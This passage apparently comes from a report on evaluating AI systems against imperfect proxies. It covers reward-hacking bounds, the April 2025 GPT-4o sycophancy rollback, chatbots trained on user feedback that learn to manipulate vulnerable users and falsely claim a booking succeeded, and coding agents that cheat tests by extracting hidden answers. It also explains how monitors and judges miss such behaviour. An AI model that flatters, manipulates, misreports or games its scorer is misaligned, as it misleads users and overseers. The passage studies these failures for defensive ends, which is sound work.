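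On the merging road, average speed qualifies as a proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes when the cars drive as people do. When Pan and colleagues' own networks controlled the cars, however, higher average speeds tended to accompany longer commutes. A correlation measured under one policy may therefore not hold under another.

Let P be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the baseline and G its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

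G ≥ (1/r) [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the baseline's. If μ(s, a) is the share of visits in which a policy takes action a in situation s, then

χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base.

The proof relies on the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. If both rewards are expressed in standard deviations from their baseline averages, subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the baseline. When the visits shift, the remainder's mean can rise by at most its baseline standard deviation times √χ². The new mean is P − rG, so P − rG cannot exceed √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

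The ratio μ_new/μ_base is the same kind of weight Bing used to evaluate other policies from its logs. In the earlier example with items A and B, χ² is 2.25, and the effective sample size is the number of impressions divided by 1 + χ². If the new policy reaches a situation that never occurs under the baseline, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, just as Bing can't use its logs to estimate how an ad it never showed would perform.

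A comparison of actions can miss a large shift in the states a system visits, because small differences accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy gives slightly too little insulin every five minutes, so that glucose rises by 0.5 milligrams per decilitre each time. Each dose is close to what the trusted policy would give in the same situation, but after a day (288 doses) glucose has risen by 144 milligrams per decilitre, from a healthy 110 to a dangerous 254. A monitor that compares glucose levels under the two policies would easily detect the difference. This distinction matters for systems that act over many steps, whereas the two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply.

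Laidlaw and colleagues tested both comparisons as penalties during training, not as detectors. They subtracted a penalty from the proxy reward when the new policy moved away from the baseline. To estimate the shift in visits, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, where values closer to zero are better. In their glucose test, health is the target and cost is the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.

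| Training | Traffic merge (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty for different visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

For glucose, the penalty on visits achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the penalty on actions achieved none. In traffic, the penalty on visits had a small advantage over the penalty on actions. In the epidemic, the penalty on visits also helped, but achieved only 11% of the possible improvement.

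These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report them for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. An operator who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the penalty strength this way.

### Preparing for the worst target

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the same criticism. Their method considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the baseline. It then trains the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of these. In the notation above, the guaranteed gain is

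G ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²).

The term χ² − P² measures the part of the shift in visits the gain in proxy reward does not account for. If a policy changed its visits only in proportion to their proxy reward, this term would be zero and the true gain would be exactly rP. A policy whose visits shift more than this might be doing something the proxy does not measure.

The table compares the two guarantees for a policy whose proxy reward is 0.5 standard deviations above the baseline's. The values of r and χ² are invented.

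| Correlation r | Shift χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee | Liu and colleagues' guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −0.88 | −0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Both bounds guarantee an improvement in true reward when the proxy is good and the shift is small, but if the shift is larger or the proxy weaker, the same gain in proxy reward can accompany a loss in true reward. An operator could use either bound as an alarm and investigate any update whose guaranteed gain is negative.

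This requires a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best one. They tried several values and kept those with the best worst-case results, r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for glucose. An operator with some measurements of the target under the baseline, such as survey answers, could at least estimate r.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method and competitive true rewards. The first result is unsurprising because their method optimises the worst case. A version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities also shows which of those quantities a policy is most likely to sacrifice. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included quantities that were missing from training.

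Their most useful finding for monitoring is that the network that estimates the shift in visits can miss new situations. Policies trained with the earlier method still reached some situations that never occurred under the baseline. The penalty should have prevented this, but the network had received too little training to recognise them. More training greatly reduced the problem in some simulators. In the epidemic and glucose tests, the network found no new situations, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones. A low estimated shift can therefore mean that the network is estimating poorly.

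### False alarms and policies that look the same

A large distance from a trusted policy does not show that the new policy is worse. The trusted policy in Polynomaly is suboptimal by design, so a policy that does much better has to behave differently. Among networks trained to avoid shooting in Riverraid, the larger ones manoeuvred better, survived longer and scored more points. A distance detector could well flag them too.

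When real cases are rare, a larger share of alarms is false, as with apparent improvements in A/B tests. In Polynomaly, 38 of the 74 policies were problematic. Suppose instead that 20 of 1,000 updates to a deployed system are problematic, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It raises 212 alarms, of which 16 are correct. Distance is therefore more useful for deciding which updates need a direct measurement of the target than for blocking updates automatically.

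A detector also becomes a proxy if engineers train a policy against it. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors to remove unwanted behaviour during training, but point out that the policy would then be optimising against the detector. For example, a policy could lower the score the detector gives it by stopping its car only when the trusted policy would also slow down.

No behavioural check can separate two policies that act alike in every situation the monitor observes. By Skalse and colleagues' formula, two policies with the same visit counts earn the same total reward under every possible reward function, including the true one, so the difference between them has no effect until the situations change. For example, a traffic policy might merge normally at every density in the test and stop on the ramp only when the highway is more crowded than in the test. The monitor would give it the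 same score as a policy that always merges.

Rare situations cause a similar problem even when the simulator includes them. If a dangerous situation arises in 1% of runs, Polynomaly's five traffic runs have a 95% chance of missing it, and its 32 epidemic runs have a 72% chance. Engineers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can reduce this number by starting some runs in unusual conditions, but they have to think of those conditions first.

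## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tests that favoured the flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Almost every test before the release had favoured the new version, but it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

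OpenAI published its own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke anonymously, and they are the only source for several important details.

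### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each reply. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

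Engineers built many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI released the one known internally as HH.

| Check before launch | Result for HH | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good | OpenAI |
| A/B test: users' opinions | Users liked it and preferred its replies | OpenAI; four unnamed employees for the preference |
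| A/B test: return visits | Users were more likely to come back daily | Four unnamed employees |
| Expert testers | Some thought it felt slightly off | OpenAI; one unnamed member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone |
| Discussion of sycophancy | The same team created a chat channel about it | Three unnamed employees |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed | OpenAI |

The two accounts are not fully consistent. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The three employees describe a team already discussing sycophancy by name. Perhaps the team recognised the behaviour but reported it as a problem of tone.

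OpenAI launched HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. For two days the company monitored early use and feedback, while users complained publicly. When one user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

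By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the metrics agreed

Thumbs-up ratings, preferences and return visits are three different measurements, but people can raise all of them because they enjoy being agreed with. Let G be how much a reply helps the user and F how much it flatters them. A simple model of metric k is

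M_k = G + b_k F + noise,

where b_k is the effect of flattery on that metric. Suppose, with invented figures, that b_k is 0.5 for ratings, 0.6 for preferences and 0.4 for return visits. If an update lowers G by 1 and raises F by 3, the three metrics rise by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Any weighted average of them also rises, provided the weights are positive.

The other tests were poorly suited to detecting flattery. Flattery has little effect on a maths score, so a maths test could not have detected it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, although they also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health.

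It would also have been useful to measure F directly. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester can therefore ask each question twice, with opposite opinions attached, and count how often the facts change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

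An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that return visits show ChatGPT is useful, which is probably right for most users. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This suggests that frequent use is a poor measure of well-being, though it does not establish that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, because lonely or unwell people may use it more. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

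Only the expert testers disagreed with the metrics. Overruling them was less obviously wrong at the time than it looks now, because testers may also object to updates that turn out well. A sensible response to a vague warning is to measure the suspected problem. For example, if raters read 300 replies from each version and found excessive praise in 5% of the old version's replies and 15% of the new version's, the difference would be 10 ± 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval), which is clear evidence of an increase.

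### When the previous version has the same fault

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. The company described it as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. They cite a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Both descriptions may be correct, since GG could be more balanced than HH and still flatter people too much. OpenAI did not want to return to a version older than GG because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding.

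GG was the default before HH, so it was presumably also the baseline in the A/B test. In an invented example, 3%, 6%, 9% and 12% of replies are sycophantic in four successive versions, the last two being GG and HH. Given enough data, a guardrail that allows an increase of up to four percentage points per update would pass every update, although the rate quadruples overall. Comparing HH with GG would show an increase of only three points. Returning to GG would remove that increase but leave users with three times the original rate.

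Operators can avoid this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one, or by setting an absolute limit on flattery. A fixed baseline becomes less useful as the product changes, because the old model may lack newer features. An absolute limit avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how much flattery is acceptable.

### Harm that averages hide

HH flattered so many people that complaints exposed it within days. A model that harms only a few people would be harder to detect. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that this would be 560,000 people. Many of them would have shown these signs without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure how many people it has harmed. An A/B test could show whether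 a new model makes such signs more common.

Suppose a new version doubles the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%.

| Users in each group | Expected cases, old version | Expected cases, new version | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 14 | Inconclusive (p ≈ 0.13) |
| 100,000 | 70 | 140 | Clear (p < 0.00001) |

The smaller test has about a one in three chance of detecting the increase. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 34,000 users in each group, and detecting a 20% increase instead of a doubling takes about 620,000.

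The usual averages would not reveal the problem in either test. Even if every user among the additional cases rated ChatGPT badly, the share of satisfied users would fall by 0.07 percentage points. These users may also be delighted with ChatGPT, and so rate it well. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. These emails were one of the first signs of trouble, but their senders could well have given the same conversations a thumbs-up.

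Someone also has to count the cases, and at the time OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Automatic counting is difficult when cases are so rare. In the larger test, a classifier that finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of other users would flag about 563 users of the old version and 625 of the new one. About 500 in each group would be false alarms, and random variation in that number would make the difference between the groups inconclusive again (p ≈ 0.07).

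Clinicians could read the roughly 1,200 flagged conversations and remove most of the false alarms, but they do not always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%.

Dividing users into segments, as PROXIMA does, helps only if one segment contains many of the susceptible people. Age and country are unlikely to identify them.

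### Training chatbots on users' reactions

Meta tested a similar reward signal on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart reaction. They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying the weight on predicted hearts but keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same, and compared them in an A/B test.

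| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate model trained on experts' preferences. It fell as hearts rose, so it revealed a problem that OpenAI's user metrics had missed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where flattery may do the most harm.

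People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. But this explains little of the 28% increase in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of replies contain "bye" and each is twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase must come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also found. Removing the unnecessary goodbyes would therefore leave most of the effect of training on hearts.

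About one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so with a million prompts each, the three versions received about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. Han and colleagues calculate their p-values as if every prompt were independent, but the same person often sends several. The smaller increase (p = 0.034) may therefore not be significant, though the larger one almost certainly is.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only some users reward bad advice. Their chatbot started as a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings.

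In one setting, simulated users described problems such as drug abuse to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Gullible users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward, because encouraging all users would have lowered its ratings.

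If 2% of users were gullible and the chatbot gave harmful advice in 80% (an invented figure) of its conversations with them, only 1.6% of all conversations would be harmful. With 2% gullible users, the trained chatbot scored about the same for sycophancy and toxicity on standard benchmarks as it had before training, presumably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. A general sycophancy test might have caught HH, but it could miss a model that flatters selectively.

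Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a simulation of travel booking where the booking tool always failed, the original training had taught the chatbot to claim that it had made the booking. With the filter, it stopped making this false claim but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

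These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers instructed the gullible ones to reward bad advice. The results therefore show what a chatbot can learn if such users exist, not how common they are. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed mental health professionals who pointed to studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That is a different kind of vulnerability, but the estimate makes a susceptible group of 2% plausible.

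### What developers have measured since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures are more relevant than benchmark scores because they come from a random sample of replies to real users.

The live figures are still hard to interpret. OpenAI gives only the relative change, so a 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The baseline was also a version of GPT-4o, which may still have been too flattering. And OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the live figures, that grader was part of the proxy, like the survey Meta used both to train and to test its recommender.

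In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in live traffic by 65% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, by 65% for self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found smaller reductions, of 39%, 52% and 42% respectively. Replies improved in both comparisons, and the figures do not contradict each other because the conversations and baselines differed.

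By 2026, OpenAI was also trying to forecast such problems before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, two leaders of the experiments with simulated users, also worked on this study. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. An automatic grader then estimates how often the new replies are bad. This is a form of counterfactual evaluation, but unlike Bing's reweighting, it can include replies the old model would never have given, because the new model writes them.

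The table gives two results for GPT-5.4, as bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, although the forecast was slightly below the old rate. These rates correspond to roughly 25 cases in about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations and 225 in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, a difference too large to be due to chance. For delusional beliefs there were only about 7 and 36 cases, so the increase could be due to chance.

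The live figures come from different months, not from an A/B test, so other causes are possible. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between models, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts.

Across the 20 kinds of behaviour tracked, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the old rates would continue. The forecasts did better when rates changed a lot. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was.

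The old model wrote every earlier reply in the simulated conversation, which may be a weakness. If a new model gradually makes people more dependent on it, the simulation will not include the resulting conversations. A monitor that compares only actions has the same problem when small differences add up over many steps. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how tools behave.

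Sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours, although OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as suitable for any property of a deployed model. The company also says it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes another way to search for problems that nobody has listed in advance. It uses language models to check past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, and then to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This could find many such problems, but it is less suitable for finding flattery, which tends to improve people's mood. It may therefore miss flattery, as the thumbs-up ratings did.

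Outsiders have less access to ChatGPT and its users' recent conversations. Anthropic has tested OpenAI's models through the interface for software developers, but warns that many of its findings will not apply to ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and filters. Auditors can also run OpenAI's simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that estimates based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to detect a large increase in bad behaviour, but not a small one.

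### Can a behaviour finding block a launch?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI still has to judge whether a finding is serious enough to stop a release, and Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses for this.

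OpenAI released one of the GPT-5 models even though it did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. The company said it would work on improvements. Its researchers had reviewed the failures involving sexually exploitative content and judged them to be of low severity. In June 2026 OpenAI said that simulated deployments had informed its release decisions, but it did not name a launch that they had stopped.

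Commercial pressure also works against blocking. Four unnamed employees said that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Even a strict rule depends on the quality of the forecasts. OpenAI's researchers completed the GPT-5.4 forecast after the release, without looking at the live results. If managers had seen it before the launch, it would have given them no reason to delay over emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts with the rates they later measure, so that outsiders can judge how far to trust the forecasts.

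## Coding agents that satisfy the scorer and not the task

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little supervision. Developers usually score its work with automatic tests. An agent can pass these tests without doing the task, either by writing code that works only for the tested cases or by tampering with the tests.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose main result depended on how METR counted cheating (METR, 2026). METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). It uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek,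 *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The same runs can give three different time horizons, depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 12 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if those runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below 12 hours, about 12 hours or above 12 hours, respectively.

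Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures underestimates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a flaw in the test as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding them assumes that the model would have solved those tasks as often as other tasks of the same length. This is probably too generous, because models seem to cheat more when a task is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) found this pattern for most of the models and games it tested.

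METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Without the cheating runs, it has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval is very wide. A horizon of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the lowest estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

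### What METR counted as cheating

METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, but does not explain how it flagged the runs. It does not publish the cheating rate either, saying only that the detected rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate of 11.3 hours depends on the detector as well as the model, because any cheating METR missed counted as a success and any honest solution it wrongly flagged counted as a failure. METR also believes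 that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often models cheat.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Scoring the same work again

Engineers can check for cheating by scoring the same output with a different evaluator. This reverses counterfactual evaluation, which usually keeps the metrics and changes the policy. It takes little work because engineers can use stored outputs and do not need new users.

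The simplest second evaluator is a set of hidden tests. Engineers show the agent some of the tests for a task and withhold the rest until it has finished. Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts lists, but instead writes one that stores the correct answers to the five visible tests. The function passes all five but fails when a hidden test uses a different list.

A gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests does not by itself show cheating, because the hidden tests may be harder. Comparing how much each rate changes between two versions of the agent is more informative. If an update raises the pass rate from 60% to 80% on visible tests but only from 58% to 59% on hidden ones (invented figures), nearly all of the improvement is specific to the visible tests. The hidden tests must also check only what the task asked for, or correct solutions will fail them too.

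Hidden tests help only if the agent cannot find them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows. Engineers can run them on a separate computer after the final submission, so that intermediate attempts reveal nothing about them. An agent that alters the program that runs the tests could still pass both the visible and the hidden ones.

Tests also miss qualities such as whether a repair is easy to maintain, so developers often use another language model to judge these. Suppose each of two graders misses 20% of bad solutions. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same solutions, the second catches nothing new. A second model with a similar training history may therefore catch fewer additional bad solutions than an independent grader would.

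Judges also make mistakes when they can see how an agent worked. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used a language model to label passages in agents' reasoning and actions as hacking or not. Its labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Detection is harder for a judge that sees only the output. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes tests of several evaluators on outputs from systems that the researchers had tampered with in six ways, such as by altering the prompt or substituting a smaller model. The tampering was designed to leave the answers correct.

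| Evaluator | Share of tampered outputs accepted |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, a more capable model | 94.1% |

The most capable judge accepted the most tampered outputs because it was best at recognising correct answers. The weaker judges probably rejected some of them by mistake. Stricter scoring reduced acceptance to 73.1%, partly because the smaller substitute model broke the required format more often. A judge asked to look for suspicious outputs did not distinguish tampered systems from clean ones. A check of the system's identity, rather than its answers, accepted none of the tampered outputs.

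An additional grader can detect when a coding agent's solution works only for the visible tests, because the code itself is faulty. It is much less likely to detect that the agent copied a correct solution from a hidden file. Engineers need a record of what the agent did to detect copying.

### Testing the evaluator

A second evaluator can show that two scores disagree, but not which one is wrong. An evaluator stress test examines one evaluator directly by making controlled changes to the outputs it scores. Let e(y) be its score for an answer y. Engineers make one copy, y_f, with different formatting but the same content, and another, y_c, with the same formatting but an error in the content. They then compare

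|e(y_f) − e(y)| with e(y) − e(y_c).

A judge's score should change little when formatting is removed and a lot when necessary code is deleted. Suppose a judge gives a program and its explanation 8.0 out of 10. Removing the headings and bold text lowers the score to 6.5, while deleting the line that handles empty input lowers it only to 7.8. An agent trained on this judge's scores would gain more from adding headings than from handling empty input.

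An evaluator can reward formatting without an agent having exploited that weakness. To check whether a new agent has, engineers can put the old and new agents' answers into the same plain format and score them again. If the new agent's lead shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.1, most of that lead came from formatting.

The changes used to test a judge need checking. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) reports that a language model asked to insert errors sometimes inserted the wrong kind, or explained an error without making it, so people reviewed every altered answer and kept only those that deserved a lower score. The researchers also collected 516 changes that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases. Without these controls, a judge that lowered its score after any change would appear good at finding errors.

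Scores can also vary when nothing changes. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, therefore scores the original answers repeatedly and uses the results as the baseline. In an audit on 250 items, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed completely to detect answers that broke the required format, but reacted much more to answers that left a requirement unmet. The judge in the invented example behaved in almost the opposite way, so engineers have to test each judge they use. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, uses a similar method to test reward models, which score answers during training. It rewrites the inputs without changing their meaning or which answer should rank higher, because good benchmark results may partly reflect overfitting.

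### Can a stress test detect hacking?

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes a general method for detecting proxy-goal optimisation. The method makes controlled changes to separate improvements in content from gains that exploit the evaluator, such as better formatting or the use of a bug in a physics simulator. The current version, from January 2026, reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning, so about 22 of every 100 alarms are false and the method misses about 18 of every 100 hacks. As with the detectors in the traffic and epidemic simulators, a larger share of alarms would be false if hacking were rarer in practice than in the test.

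There is good reason to doubt these figures. The original version from July 2025, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports the same precision and recall for a different method, a set of six detectors without any stress test. Even if the two methods share some code or data, their results are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a percentage point.

The original version also contradicts itself about its data. It reports precision and recall on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled as hacking or not, but describes all 2,156 as free of hacking when explaining how the researchers trained a comparison method. Another problem is that two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, which operators usually cannot measure. Stress-testing an evaluator is a sound idea, and the other studies show how to do it carefully, but the study by Shihab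 and colleagues is weak evidence of how much hacking stress-testing would catch.

### Planting shortcuts to count hacks

Roth and colleagues avoid the need for a judge by putting shortcuts into an environment and recording whether an agent uses them. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, and planted four kinds of shortcut:

- a hidden file with the solution
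- a bug in the game's rules, which the agent can find by reading the source code
- a file that reveals the opponent's instructions
- a file that lets the agent add text to what the opponent sees

In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, so the puzzle takes far fewer moves. A program flags an agent as soon as the agent reads the solution or uses the bug. Each model played each game in five sequences of three rounds, with memory of earlier rounds in the same sequence. The table shows the share of sequences in which each model used a shortcut at least once.

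| Model | Solution file | Rule bug | Read opponent's instructions | Alter opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% |
| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 40% | 31% | 3% | 19.0% |
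| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 29% | 0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 24% | 40% | 27% | 3% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% | 28.5% |

The averages hide large differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the rule bugs least but was the only model that often altered its opponent's input, so a model's rate for one shortcut is a poor guide to its rate for another. The samples are also small. Five games had a rule bug, so each figure in that column comes from about 25 sequences. At that size, the 95% interval around a rate of 40% is roughly ±19 percentage points.

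The program reliably counts the cases where an agent opened a file. Whether opening it was cheating is less clear, because the instructions told agents to follow the rules of the game but did not forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may use a bug by mistake. A model that does not understand Tower of Hanoi could well put a large disk on a small one.

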